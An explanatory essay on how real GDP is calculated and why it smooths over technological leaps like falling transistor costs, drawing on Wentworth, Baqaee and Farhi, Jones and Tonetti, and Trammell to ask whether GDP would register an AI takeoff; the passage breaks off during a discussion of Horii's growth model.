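# Why GDP smooths over sudden technological change, and whether it would register an AI takeoff

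## What does real GDP measure, and how is it calculated?

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of all the final goods and services that a country produces in a given period, usually a quarter or a year. Nominal GDP values that output at that period's prices. Real GDP removes the effect of price changes to track quantities. If every price doubled and people kept making and buying the same things, nominal GDP would double and real GDP would not change. Reports of "economic growth" nearly always refer to real GDP. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) compiles both measures as part of the National Income and Product Accounts (NIPA).

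Real GDP looks oddly steady compared with the history of technology. The usual example is transistors, the tiny switches that make up every computer chip. Courtland's *How Much Did Early Transistors Cost?* reports the engineer Carver Mead's recollection that students at Caltech paid about a dollar for a single transistor around 1960. *From a story on the Memristor*, a post on the blog The Unbroken Window, quotes a magazine story that put the price of later ones at less than a dollar per billion. The price therefore fell by a factor of at least a billion, and adjusting for inflation would make the fall larger. Google claims that the cost per transistor stopped falling about ten years ago, which would not change the earlier fall, and PC Gamer's *Google says per-transistor chip costs stopped getting cheaper 10 years ago* finds the claim hard to reconcile with the retail prices of processors.

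By contrast, real GDP grew a little over sixfold from 1960 to 2021, and 6.8-fold from 1960 to 2025. The official index was 17.8 in 1960, 109.8 in 2021 and 121.6 in 2025, according to *Real gross domestic product (chain-type quantity index)* in FRED, the database of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. Real GDP in the four quarters to September 2026 totaled about 24.4 trillion dollars at 2017 prices in FRED's *Real Gross Domestic Product (ND000334Q)*, seven times the 3.5 trillion for 1960 in FRED's *Real Gross Domestic Product*.

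On a logarithmic scale, where steady percentage growth appears as a straight line, real GDP since 1960 is close to straight, although growth slowed from an average of about 3.5% a year up to 2000 to about 2.1% since. The best year was 1984, when it grew just over 7%, and the worst was 2009, when it fell 2.6%. A reader would struggle to tell from the line alone when the integrated circuit, the personal computer or the smartphone was introduced. The years 1997 to 2000, each with growth above 4%, come closest to a visible mark, but growth was faster in the mid-1960s.

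John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, drew this contrast in *What Do GDP Growth Curves Really Mean?* (2021). He guessed, without data, that transistors had become a trillion times cheaper. He also thought that in 1960 a laptop, a smartphone or an internet connection would each have cost at least a hundred times the average annual income, if anyone could have supplied one at all. Real GDP, he wrote, "ought to have grown by a factor of hundreds".

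AI forecasters use GDP as a yardstick because it puts every industry on one scale, and because people who disagree about what AI can do will still accept the same published number. For example, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano calls an AI "takeoff" (the period in which AI goes from a small influence on the world to an overwhelming one) slow if world output doubles over some four-year interval before it first doubles within one year. Some forecasters also take the smoothness of past GDP as evidence that AI's effects will arrive gradually. Wentworth rejects this inference because he expects real GDP to look smooth even after a massive jump in AI.

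### Final goods, value added and imports

The accounts cover production, so they need a rule for which activities count. BEA's *Fundamental Concepts* (2019) calls the dividing line the production boundary. Cooking a meal in a restaurant counts as production, but cooking the same meal at home does not. The sale of an old house doesn't count either, although the estate agent's fee does.

Inside the boundary, the main danger is counting the same thing repeatedly. Take a laptop that a shop sells for $800, with invented figures for the firms behind it:

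| Firm | Pays other firms | Sells for | Value added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silicon supplier | $0 | $20 | $20 |
| Chip maker | $20 | $150 | $130 |
| Laptop maker | $150 | $600 | $450 |
| Shop | $600 | $800 | $200 |

Adding up all the sales would give $1,570 and count the silicon four times. The silicon and the chip are intermediate goods, which other firms use up in making something else, while the laptop is a final good. Value added is a firm's sales minus the intermediate goods and services it buys. Across the four firms it totals $800, the price of the laptop. Under BEA's definition, which the data site DatasetIQ reproduces, GDP can therefore be calculated either as the value of output minus whatever producers used up in making it or as the sum of final spending, with the same result. The industry accounts trace the flows between industries and show how much value each one adds (BEA, 2019).

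So transistors mostly enter GDP inside other things. An American chip that goes into an American laptop is not counted separately as final spending. An exported chip is, because it leaves the country's production chain. If chips become cheaper and laptop makers pass the saving on, the gain enters real GDP through the price of laptops.

Final spending has four parts: consumption, investment, government purchases and net exports. In the United States, consumption makes up about two-thirds of GDP, business investment around 15% and government purchases slightly under 20%, according to Lumen Learning's *Measuring the Size of the Economy*. The first three categories include spending on imports. If an American firm pays $1 million for a server made in Taiwan, investment rises by $1 million even though the server was not produced in the United States. Statisticians therefore subtract the $1 million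 as an import, which leaves GDP unchanged.

The imported server left GDP unchanged. BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) describes imports as "a subtraction in the calculation of GDP", which is easy to misread as meaning that the server made the economy smaller. A separate aggregate, gross domestic purchases, measures the total that Americans buy, regardless of where it comes from. BEA defines it as GDP less net exports.

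Adding up incomes also provides a check on GDP. Every dollar of value added becomes wages, profit, interest, rent or tax, so the sum of these, gross domestic income (GDI), should equal GDP. BEA estimated that in the third quarter of 2026 real GDI grew at an annual rate of 4.4% and real GDP at 4.3%. The close match is reassuring about the dollar totals, which come from largely different records, but it doesn't test the price adjustment, because BEA converts GDI into real terms with the price index for GDP.

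### One product through the calculation

To compare American consumers' laptop purchases in two successive years, BEA first has to estimate how much they spent. It draws on surveys of retailers, company reports and, every several years, much fuller benchmark data. For many consumer goods, it uses one method in benchmark years and another, called retail control, in the years between (BEA 2022, table of sources and methods). The accounts run on an accrual basis, so a sale of goods counts when ownership passes, not when the money arrives (BEA 2019, glossary). Suppose spending on laptops rises from $50 billion in the first year to $55 billion in the second.

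The next step is to build a price index, which tracks the price of a set of goods over time. Price collectors record the prices of particular models each month. When a maker replaces a model with a better one, statisticians have to judge how much of any price difference reflects the improvement, sometimes by estimating what each feature is worth (hedonic adjustment). If they conclude that a laptop of the same quality has become 20% cheaper, the index falls from 100 to 80.

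Statisticians then divide spending by the price index. Dividing $55 billion by 0.80 gives $68.75 billion at the first year's prices, so nominal spending on laptops rose by 10% while real output rose by 37.5%. This calculation doesn't require counting laptops, and the result would not match a count, because a better laptop counts as more output. Real GDP measures the quantity of most goods and services this way, so any uncertainty about the price index is equally uncertainty about the quantity.

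BEA repeats this division for many categories and combines the results into one growth rate, weighting each category by roughly its share of spending. It then links each period's growth to the last to form a chained index. Wentworth says that real GDP is not nominal GDP divided by inflation, and he is right in the sense that BEA does the division for each category before combining them, rather than applying one inflation rate to the total.

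This calculation produces an index, with 2017 set to 100. To express it in dollars, BEA multiplies it by nominal GDP in 2017, about $19.6 trillion, so the 2025 index of 121.6 becomes roughly $23.9 trillion in "chained 2017 dollars". The choice of 2017 affects the level of a chained series but not its growth rates. The Moody's Analytics data page *United States* lists nominal GDP of $32.5 trillion and real GDP of $24.3 trillion for the second quarter of 2026, so prices were on average about a third higher than in 2017.

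Prices also provide a common unit for adding laptops to haircuts. An $800 laptop counts as much as forty $20 haircuts, on the reasoning that buyers would not pay those prices unless the last laptop and the last forty haircuts were worth about the same to them. People have long disagreed about how closely growth in this total tracks anything people care about.

Durán and Licandro (2022), in *Is the output growth rate in NIPA a welfare measure?*, defend the official method within limits. They prove that, for a broad family of economic models, the growth rate in the American accounts matches a change in welfare, measured by how much income households would need at today's prices to be as well off as they will be with tomorrow's income and prices. The proof concerns the change from one moment to the next, with tastes held fixed. They call this welfare "in a very narrow sense", which leaves out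 inequality and everything for which the accounts have no monetary value. Their result supports reading this year's growth as a gain to this year's buyers. It gives much less support to the claim that Americans in 2026 are collectively seven times as well off as Americans in 1960, or to Wentworth's factor of hundreds.

### Productivity

Two further statistics build on real GDP, and discussions of technology often prefer them. Labour productivity is real output divided by hours worked. Total factor productivity (TFP) is output per combined unit of labour and capital, and economists usually calculate its growth as a remainder:

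TFP growth = output growth − (capital's share of income × growth in capital) − (labour's share of income × growth in hours)

Suppose output grows by 3%, hours by 1% and the stock of machines, buildings and software by 4%, with a third of income going to the owners of capital. Labour productivity rises by about 2%. TFP rises by 3 − 4/3 − 2/3, or 1%. The other percentage point of labour productivity growth came from an increase in capital per hour worked.

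People often use TFP to measure technology, although the calculation includes no direct observation of it. If faulty price indexes lower measured real GDP growth by half a percentage point, labour productivity growth in the example falls from 2% to 1.5%, and TFP growth from 1% to 0.5%. Computers are a harder case because errors in their prices also distort the measured capital stock. Even perfect price indexes would not entirely solve the problem, because the weights in real output come from what buyers are willing to pay. Durán and Licandro argue that measured productivity therefore mixes what producers can do with what consumers want.

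### Three senses in which GDP can smooth a jump

When people say that GDP "smooths over" a sudden technological change, they may mean that the jump is small relative to total GDP, that statisticians have mismeasured it, or that it appears in the data late. Each of these claims needs its own evidence.

A jump in one industry's output can be real and correctly measured but still add little to GDP growth. The National Academies' *Productivity and Cyclicality in Semiconductors* (2004) includes a table by the economist Kenneth Flamm showing that American semiconductor makers contributed 0.04% of GDP in 1958, 0.09% in 1965 and 0.77% in 1997. If the industry had doubled its real output within a single year in the mid-1960s, that would have added about a tenth of a percentage point to GDP growth, well within the normal variation. Better price statistics would not have made the jump easier to see.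 These shares measure only the industry's direct weight in GDP. They leave out what computer makers and their customers did with the chips, so they understate the importance of semiconductors to the economy.

If the price index misses some of a product's quality improvement, real GDP growth is understated. Suppose statisticians had missed half of the laptops' quality improvement and recorded a price fall of 10% instead of the true 20%. Dividing $55 billion by 0.90 gives $61.1 billion, so measured growth would be 22% instead of 37.5%. Something like this happened with computers. In *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, Nordhaus estimated that computing performance had improved by a factor of between 1.7 trillion and 76 trillion since the days of manual calculation. His performance-based prices fell markedly more than those in the official statistics. His range is wide because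 the estimate depends on which standard of performance is used, and a statistical agency has to choose one.

A jump in output can also show up late in GDP figures. BEA publishes its first estimate of a quarter's GDP about a month after the quarter ends and revises it as fuller data arrive. For the third quarter of 2026, it first estimated growth at an annual rate of 3.4%, then raised it to 4.3% a month later, mainly because investment and consumer spending had been higher than it thought. BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 2nd Quarter 2026* (2026) put second-quarter growth at 1.5%, and by November the estimate was 2.2%. Revisions of this size matter when looking for a change of one or two points. A far longer delay occurs during the years firms take to buy new machines, work out what to do with them and retrain their staff. During those years output may rise slowly even if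 the invention was sudden, and a smooth GDP line is then accurate.

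## Why does a leap in one industry move GDP so little?

Because BEA weights each category by its expenditure share, the fraction of total spending that goes to it, real GDP growth is close to a weighted average of the growth of every good and service:

real GDP growth ≈ w₁g₁ + w₂g₂ + … + wₙgₙ

Here w is a good's share of spending and g is the growth in its real output. If a good accounts for 2% of spending and its output grows by 50% in a year, it adds one percentage point to GDP growth. If it accounts for only 0.1% of spending, roughly the share of American semiconductor makers in the mid-1960s, the same growth adds 0.05 percentage points.

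Spending shares are sensible weights for small changes, but technological leaps are large changes. Most of the disagreement about GDP and technology is over how those weights change during a leap.

### Hulten's theorem

A leap usually happens inside production, at a chip plant or a power station, and reaches shoppers only indirectly. In 1978 the economist Charles Hulten worked out how much a productivity gain at one producer raises productivity in the whole economy. Baqaee and Farhi (2019), in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks*, give his theorem as:

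d log TFP = λ₁ d log A₁ + λ₂ d log A₂ + … + λₙ d log Aₙ

Here d log means a small proportional change, A₁ is the first producer's productivity, and λ₁, its "Domar weight", is that producer's sales divided by GDP. So if an industry with sales worth 4% of GDP becomes 1% more productive, total factor productivity rises by 0.04%.

Each firm is weighted by its sales because a productivity gain also saves inputs that other firms produced, even though using sales looks like the double counting that GDP is supposed to avoid. In the earlier example of the $800 laptop, the chip maker sells $150 of chips per laptop, so its weight is 150/800, or about 19%. If it becomes 1% more productive, it can make the same chips with 1% less of everything it uses, which frees $1.50 of inputs, or 0.19% of the laptop's price. Those inputs include silicon from another firm, so the chip maker's own value added of $130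 would be too small a base. The weights of the four firms in the chain add up to 1.96. A 1% gain at all four would raise output by nearly 2%, because each firm's saving makes the next firm's inputs cheaper.

The theorem applies to an efficient economy, where workers, machines and materials already go where they are worth most. A small improvement would cause some of them to move. But a small move away from the best arrangement gains or loses almost nothing, so only the direct saving matters. Anyone who knows an industry's sales can therefore ignore who supplies whom and how easily customers could switch to something else.

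Baqaee and Farhi show where this shortcut fails. Walmart and electricity production each have sales of about 4% of US GDP, so the theorem implies that the same shock to either would have the same effect on GDP. But if Walmart lost most of its capacity, shoppers would go to other shops, whereas most businesses can't do much without electricity. The theorem is a first-order approximation that uses the Domar weights at the starting point, and those weights change as the shock grows. They stay constant only in a Cobb–Douglas economy, in which every household and firm always spends the same fraction of its budget on each thing. In that case the formula is exact for a change of any size.

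### Apples and brass

In *What Do GDP Growth Curves Really Mean?*, Wentworth imagines an economy that produces only apples and brass. A new technique cuts the price of brass tenfold, and people buy five times as much of it.

| | Apple price | Apples | Brass price | Brass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 0 | $1 | 3 | $1 | 3 |
| Year 1 | $1 | 3 | $0.10 | 15 |

At year 0's prices, output triples from $6 to $18. At year 1's prices, it rises from $3.30 to $4.50, a factor of only 1.36. The quantities are the same in both calculations. Brass makes up half of year 0's output at the old prices but 9% at the new ones, so its fivefold increase raises the total much less in the second calculation.

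Using the old prices overstates growth, because it values the fifteenth unit of brass at what people paid when they were buying only three. The new prices understate growth by valuing all the brass at ten cents a unit, although people had willingly paid a dollar each for the first three. The Fisher index, which BEA uses, takes the geometric mean of the two growth factors, which here is √(3 × 1.36) ≈ 2.02.

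That is a good compromise here. Brass became ten times cheaper relative to apples, and people bought five times as much of it relative to apples. This implies an elasticity of substitution (how readily buyers switch between goods when relative prices change) of about 0.7. If buyers had that elasticity throughout, they ended up as well off as they would have been with 1.95 times as much of both goods. When the elasticity is below one, the two goods are complements, and spending falls on the one that gets cheaper. In Wentworth's table, spending on brass falls from $3 to $1.50.

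### Do revolutionised goods lose their weight?

Wentworth concludes that goods whose prices drop dramatically "are downweighted to near-zero, in hindsight". This is true of real GDP measured at the fixed prices of a recent year. Each time statisticians move the base year forward, they revalue all past output at newer prices, which shrinks the contribution to past growth of anything that has since become cheap.

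Durán and Licandro explain why BEA stopped using a fixed base year. From the mid-1980s, BEA adjusted equipment prices for quality, so they fell steadily relative to other prices, and measured equipment investment grew much faster than consumption of services and everyday goods. A base year's higher equipment prices therefore soon gave equipment too much weight. BEA had to keep revising the base year and eventually switched to a chained index, which applies the Fisher formula to each pair of successive periods. European statisticians also use a chained index, but with the Laspeyres formula, which takes prices only from the earlier period.

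Wentworth knows this. He dates the American switch to 1996, acknowledges that the graph at the top of his post shows the chained series, and says he tried the new method and found the long-run lesson "basically similar". That overstates the similarity. A chained index values the growth of computers between 1984 and 1985 at the prices of those two years, so price changes in 2026 can't affect it. A good's influence on later growth does fade if its expenditure share falls, but if its share holds steady, the tenth halving of its price adds as much to GDP growth as the first.

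Computers show how far this fading goes. In *Past Automation and Future A.I*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) track the share of income in the American private business sector that goes to owners of computing equipment. It rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% during the dot-com boom of the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0%, while computing power grew enormously. Growth accounting weights computers by this income share rather than by their share of spending. The weight has fallen by almost a third from its peak but is still far from zero.

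The fall in transistor prices would have moved GDP only modestly even without any fading. Suppose chips had kept a constant weight of 0.5% of GDP, which lies within the range that Flamm found for the industry between 1958 and 1997. A billionfold productivity gain would then have multiplied output by 1,000,000,000 to the power of 0.005, which is about 1.11. Sixty years of the most dramatic cost reduction in industrial history would have added 11%. Small weights throughout explain most of Wentworth's puzzle, and shrinking weights explain less of it than he suggests. (The calculation leaves out goods that did not exist at the start, such as the smartphone, which raise a separate problem.)

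### A sector that becomes a thousand times cheaper

How much a large price fall is worth depends heavily on substitution. Suppose a sector takes 5% of spending and its price then falls to a thousandth of what it was. Everyone has the same tastes, with the same elasticity of substitution s between all goods (economists call these CES preferences, for "constant elasticity of substitution"), and the total amount of money that people spend stays fixed. Real consumption then changes by the factor

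C = (a₁p₁^(1−s) + a₂p₂^(1−s))^(1/(s−1))

where each a is a starting share of spending and each p is a new price relative to the old one. Here that means C = (0.95 + 0.05 × 0.001^(1−s))^(1/(s−1)). The formula breaks down at exactly s = 1, but as s approaches one, C approaches 1,000^0.05.

| Elasticity s | Gain if the sector is 1,000 times cheaper | Sector's new share of spending | Gain if the sector is free | Loss if the sector is 1,000 times dearer |
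|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 0.005% | 5% | 98% |
| 0.5 | 10% | 0.2% | 11% | 84% |
| 1 | 41% | 5% | unlimited | 29% |
| 2 | 51-fold | 98% | unlimited | 5% |

At s = 0 people consume everything in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. The price fall frees almost all of the 5% of the budget that used to go to this sector. People spread that money across everything, so they can consume about 1/0.95 times as much as before, a gain of about 5%. Making the sector free would add little to that. At s = 0.5 people also shift toward the cheap good, which roughly doubles the gain. But they still need the goods that made up the other 95% of the budget, and those are no cheaper than before, so the gain can never exceed 11%.

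When sectors are complements (s below one), the cheap sector's term in the formula shrinks toward zero as its price falls, so the total gain can't exceed a factor of (1/0.95)^(1/(1−s)). This ceiling rises steeply as s approaches one. At s = 0.9 it is a gain of 67%, although a thousandfold price fall produces a gain of only 29%.

At s = 1 there is no ceiling. People keep spending 5% of their money on the sector however cheap it becomes, so each halving of the price makes them about 3.5% better off. Hulten's formula, applied to the whole change with a constant weight, gives exactly this 41%, so it would overstate the gain fourfold at s = 0.5.

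When s is above one, the cheap good replaces other goods. At s = 2, its share of spending rises from 5% to over 98% and real consumption grows 51-fold, so the starting share is a poor predictor of the outcome. Anyone who argues that AI's effects must stay small because its current share of GDP is small is assuming that it won't substitute for much else.

A chained Fisher index comes close to these figures if the price falls gradually. With ten annual halvings (a 1,024-fold fall) and s = 1, it gives growth of about 45%, against a true gain of 41%. If the whole thousandfold fall happened between one year and the next, the formula would give a 7.3-fold increase at s = 1, and 67% growth instead of 10% at s = 0.5. It would overshoot because half of the formula values the new quantity at last year's price. The official method therefore doesn't inherently hide an abrupt leap, and it could greatly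 exaggerate one if buyers responded fully within the year. In practice they would need time to find uses for so much of the good, and while s stays close to zero, measured growth stays close to 5%.

Most estimates of s between broad sectors are below one. Baqaee and Farhi cite several supply-chain studies in which the elasticity between different inputs over a business cycle was well below one and sometimes close to zero. Substitution is much easier between firms within a sector, as in the Walmart case. So a leap at one carmaker can win it the whole car market, but if every carmaker makes the same leap, the gain is limited by how many cars people want.

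### Baumol's cost disease

When sectors are complements, spending shifts toward those that improve slowly, as the economist William Baumol described in 1967. Rising productivity in manufacturing raises wages there, so employers in services such as teaching or nursing have to pay more to keep their staff, even though a nurse can look after only a few more patients than before. Nursing becomes more expensive relative to televisions, but people still want it, so a growing share of spending goes to it.

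Total growth is the average of each sector's growth, weighted by its share of spending. If two sectors each have half of spending, and one grows by 5% a year and the other by 1%, total growth is 3%. If the fast sector's share later drops to a fifth, total growth falls to 1.8%, although neither sector has slowed down.

Baqaee and Farhi estimate that this process took 20 percentage points off the total growth of American TFP between 1948 and 2014. That is about 0.3 points a year, a substantial loss when TFP typically grows by about 1% a year. The estimate depends on the elasticities in their model, but anyone can see the rising weight of slow sectors in the accounts, and it reflects what people choose to buy. Baumol's account also keeps the most useful part of Wentworth's argument, that growth comes to depend on the goods that technology has improved least. This happens because spending shifts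 toward those goods, though only gradually and only when the goods are complements.

### Large shocks

In the table above, at s = 0.5, a sector with 5% of spending adds 10% to real consumption if it becomes a thousand times cheaper, but cuts it by 84% if it becomes a thousand times more expensive. Baqaee and Farhi find the same asymmetry in a model of the American economy with many linked industries and realistic complementarities. Positive shocks to one sector raise output less than Hulten's theorem implies, and negative shocks lower it more. A large negative shock to oil and gas does much more damage than a similar shock to retail, although retail is bigger.

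Their method is to add a second term to the theorem. Since the slope is the Domar weight, the curvature is the rate at which that weight changes as productivity changes:

change in log output ≈ λ × (change in log A) + ½ × (change in λ) × (change in log A)

The correction in effect uses the average of the industry's share before and after the shock. In the oil crises of the 1970s, the supply of oil fell and its price shot up. Oil's share of world spending rose because buyers had few alternatives. The estimated loss is 0.23% of world output using only the initial share, and 0.61% when the rise in the share is included. The correction doesn't require assuming particular elasticities, since the observed change in the share already reflects them.

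If an industry's productivity soars while its share of GDP shrinks, buyers are running out of valuable uses for the extra output. If its share rises as its price falls, they are finding new uses for the output or buying it in place of something else. Computing's share rose as prices fell in the late 1990s, but it has shrunk since about 2000 while productivity soared.

### Weak links

Growth economists have applied the same reasoning to automation. *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (Conversable Economist, 2026) traces the idea to Michael Kremer's 1993 "O-ring" model, named after the rubber seals whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*. In the model, the weakest part of a process limits the whole. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied this to AI in a 2019 paper. As Jones and Tonetti summarise it, bottlenecks may hold back growth even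 when AI automates a great deal, but growth can still become explosive if AI fully automates the production of both goods and ideas.

Charles Jones has since made "weak links" central to his explanation of why computing didn't transform growth. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), he points out that people now have about 100 million times as many transistors on their desks as in the 1970s but are not 100 million times more productive. Although computers invert matrices almost instantly, a person still has to decide which matrix to invert.

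Jones and Tonetti turn this into a model in which output depends on many tasks, with an elasticity of substitution between them that they set at 0.3. They then ask what would happen if machines could perform some of the tasks without limit. The gain is

(1 / (1 − share))^(s/(1−s))

where "share" is the fraction of GDP that currently pays for those tasks. Software is about 2% of GDP, so unlimited free software would raise GDP by about 2% if s were 0.5, and by less at 0.3. Automating half of all labour, which they take as a stand-in for cognitive work and which accounts for a third of GDP, would raise GDP by about 18%. With s at 0.75, the same automation would raise it more than threefold.

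These ceilings are lower than the ones in the thousandfold example because Jones and Tonetti hold the output of all other tasks fixed. The exponent in their formula is s/(1−s), where the earlier one was 1/(1−s). The earlier formula assumes that the people and machines that used to produce the now-free good move to producing something else. This makes little difference for software but a large one for cognitive labour. At s = 0.3, the gain rises from under 20% to about 78% if everyone who did cognitive work moves to the remaining tasks and does them as well as the people already there. Retraining a bookkeeper as an electrician takes years, so the lower figure is more plausible in the short run and the higher one after workers have retrained. Much of the dispute over how quickly AI could raise GDP is about this movement of workers, which neither formula settles.

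The choice of 0.3 matters at least as much. Jones and Tonetti justify it mainly with estimates of the elasticity between capital and labour, which average 0.3 in one large survey and run from 0.4 to 0.7 in the recent studies they cite. They argue that the capital-labour elasticity sets an upper limit on the elasticity between individual tasks. They also read the falling income share of computers since 2000 as evidence of an elasticity below one. In their own model, however, better machines push that share down while the spread of machines to new tasks pushes it up. A single series can't separate the two effects, and the second can outweigh the first for a while, as it did when the share rose in the late 1990s.

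Their historical results suggest that almost all growth came from putting machines to work on more tasks. If American businesses had automated no more tasks after 1950, while machines kept improving at the tasks they already did, 87% of the TFP growth between 1950 and 2023 would have disappeared, because improving machines at the same few tasks brings diminishing returns. The finding rests on shaky data, since Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to estimate which tasks firms had automated in each decade. If firms automated at half the pace ChatGPT reported, the estimate of how much faster machines improved than people falls from at least 3.6 percentage points a year to at least 0.1, and the 87% figure would no longer hold.

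Jones and Tonetti simulate an economy in which automation also speeds up research. If AI continues the pattern of past automation, income per person in 2060 is 13% higher than it would be with steady growth. If all machines improve as fast as those in the computer industry, annual growth in 2040 is nearly 10% in their March 2026 draft and 13% in slides that Jones presented in May. In that scenario, income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some tasks always need people. The exact numbers are uncertain, since the 2040 figure rose by about a third between the two versions.

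Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) accepts much of this reasoning but still expects growth of at least 30% by 2040, because it expects automation to come earlier than Jones does. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes a model by Davidson and colleagues in which growth can accelerate without limit despite bottlenecks, if tasks are automated fast enough. Both sides therefore accept that complements impose a ceiling at any given moment, but they disagree about how quickly automation can remove the tasks that keep it low.

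### When many sectors move at once

The weighted average keeps GDP smooth only while leaps and falls are confined to small parts of the economy. In the second quarter of 2020, governments closed businesses and people stayed at home to avoid Covid-19. Restaurants, hotels, airlines, dental practices and car plants cut output within weeks. American real GDP fell by roughly 8% in three months, or about 28% at an annual rate, the steepest drop since quarterly records began in 1947.

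The fall is this large because it spans many sectors. If a sector with 1% of spending shut down completely, GDP would fall by about one point before any knock-on effects. If sectors with 40% of spending cut their output by a fifth, GDP would fall by eight points, even if no industry disappeared. Complementarity can add to the damage, since a missing component can stop a production line that has everything else it needs. Jones lists the pandemic's supply-chain problems among his examples of such weak links.

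Annual figures hide much of this collapse because output recovered strongly in the following quarter. Real GDP fell less in 2020 as a whole than in 2009, so the annual data alone look like an ordinary bad recession.

An upward jump of the same size would require sectors that make up 40% of spending to raise output by a fifth within three months. A restaurant can close overnight, but it needs more cooks, tables and customers to serve a fifth more meals.

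## Can new goods hold GDP growth down even when everything is measured correctly?

Baumol's argument requires that some goods improve slowly. People who expect AI and robots to automate everything reply that no such goods will remain. In *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, Philip Trammell (2026) argues that GDP growth could stay low even then, because technology that makes old goods abundant also creates new ones, and spending shifts to the new goods. GDP could therefore grow slowly during enormous technical progress even if statisticians measured everything correctly.

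He accepts that real GDP is a good guide for many comparisons. People usually live better in countries with higher GDP, in booms than in slumps, and in this century than in the last. But if someone phoned from 2046 to report which of two futures technology had brought, he writes, people today should often hope for the one with slower GDP growth.

### Why the order of events matters

Preferences are homothetic if a person who prefers one basket of goods to another would still prefer it after both baskets grew by the same factor. If everyone has the same homothetic preferences, rich and poor people divide their budgets in the same proportions.

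Real GDP growth tracks growth in people's satisfaction, U, if U can be scored so that doubling every quantity doubles it. In a competitive market, relative prices reflect how much buyers value one more unit of each good, so a good's share of spending, w, equals xUₓ/U, where x is its quantity and Uₓ is the extra satisfaction from one more unit. Adding up each good's share times its growth rate gives exactly the growth rate of U. Since U depends only on what people consume today, the order in which goods became plentiful can't affect total growth.

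Real preferences aren't homothetic. A starving person spends almost all their money on food, while a billionaire spends only a tiny share on it. *When GDP Misleads* (Trammell and Jones, 2026) identifies two features of preferences that together make them non-homothetic. People get their fill of any one good, and they can live without some goods entirely. Offered either a full meal or a crumb of bread with two seconds of music, most people would take the meal. If both offers grew a millionfold, they would take the bread and music, because nobody can use a million meals.

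Without the condition, real GDP becomes path-dependent, which means that two economies can start and finish with the same goods and still record different growth. Suppose that satisfaction from bread and music is log(bread) + music, and that people start with one unit of each. Bread's share of spending is then 1/(1 + music), so it falls as music becomes plentiful. Both goods eventually double:

| Order of events | Real GDP after the first step | Real GDP at the end |
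|---|---|---|
| Bread doubles, then music | 1.41 | 2.12 |
| Music doubles, then bread | 1.50 | 1.89 |
| Both double together | – | 2.00 |

People end up with two units of each good in all three cases. Real GDP grows least when music comes first, because bread then makes up only a third of spending when its quantity doubles. All prices and quantities in the table are measured correctly.

Durán and Licandro's proof is consistent with this, because it covers only the change from one moment to the next. Trammell and Jones say that economists have understood the problem since the 1970s but often ignore it.

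### Food and string quartets

Trammell's simplest example starts with an economy that produces only food, and food output grows by 5% a year. Someone then invents the string quartet. Once people consume a noticeable amount of quartet music, its quantity grows by 1% a year. Food output still grows by 5% a year, so people lose nothing and gain music.

Each good gives satisfaction

u(c) = ū + (c + c̄)^(1−θ)/(1−θ), with θ greater than 1

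Here c is the quantity, ū is a ceiling that satisfaction approaches but never reaches, and c̄ is a constant that makes satisfaction zero when the quantity is zero. As food becomes abundant, the value of an extra unit falls faster than the quantity rises, so people spend a shrinking share of their money on it. If θ is 2, the ratio of food spending to quartet spending eventually falls by about 4% a year, so it halves roughly every 17 years.

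As spending moves to quartets, real GDP growth falls from 5% towards 1%. Over a century, 5% growth multiplies output by 131 and 1% growth multiplies it by 2.7. The gap between the economies with and without quartets opens more slowly than this, because spending shifts gradually, but it grows without limit. The economy with quartets has lower real GDP, although everyone in it is better off.

If the quartets later disappear, real GDP falls further, because their output shrinks while they account for a large share of spending. People then have the same food they would have had if nobody had ever invented quartets, but real GDP is lower.

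The result depends on the new good growing more slowly than the old one, but many new goods, such as semiconductors, have grown much faster. Trammell gives two reasons why more variety could still slow growth. Researchers have to divide their effort among more goods, so each good may improve more slowly. And if firms get better at making something mainly through practice, they learn slowly while a new good is expensive and they make little of it.

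He illustrates the first reason with researchers who can raise the productivity of a single good by 5% a year, or of n goods by 5/n% each, so growth with ten goods is 0.5%. If the only uncertainty about the future is how many goods people will invent, the better futures are those with more goods, and they always have lower GDP growth. Yet richer countries in this example would still be better off than poorer ones, and later centuries better off than earlier ones. So we can't use the historical link between GDP and living standards to decide which future to prefer.

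### Every good becomes free, and growth stays constant

In a second model, Trammell imagines an endless series of goods and lets the output of every one become infinite. At time t, good n costs n − t, so its cost falls steadily until it becomes free at time n. A quantity x of any good adds 1 − e^(−x) units of satisfaction, so no good can add more than one unit.

People consume every free good without limit and spend their fixed budget on the goods that will become free within the next unit of time. A good that will become free after a time i sells in the quantity −log(i), so its output grows slowly in the middle of its paid life and very fast at the start and end. Dividing the goods into groups gives these figures:

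| Time until the good is free | Share of spending | Growth rate of output | Contribution to GDP growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 to 1 | 2% | 2,070% | 40 points |
| 0.5 to 0.9 | 38% | 417% | 160 points |
| 0.1 to 0.5 | 54% | 296% | 160 points |
| 0 to 0.1 | 6% | 714% | 40 points |
| Already free | 0% | – | 0 points |

Total growth is always 400% per unit of time. The unit is arbitrary, so if one unit is 200 years, growth is 2% a year. Goods keep moving down the table, and by the time a good's output explodes, nobody is spending money on it. Trammell compares this with books. Anyone can open as many digital copies of the *Canterbury Tales* as they like, but readers spend their money on new books.

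He tentatively suggests that something like this explains why growth in the richest countries has been so steady. However, satisfaction in the model also rises steadily, by one unit per unit of time, so constant GDP growth reasonably describes how people's lives improve there. In the model, explosive output of individual goods need not make GDP explode. But the model fixes the pace at which goods become free, and if AI doubled that pace, GDP growth would double too.

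### Steady growth from a steady flow of new goods

In *Non-Exponential Growth Theory*, the economist Ryo Horii (2023) arrives at a similar mechanism while asking why American growth has been so stable since about 1830. Most theories assume that past discoveries make new ones easier to exactly the degree needed for steady growth. If the effect is slightly too weak, growth dies out. Horii finds little evidence for this coincidence and shows that the official method can produce steady growth without it.

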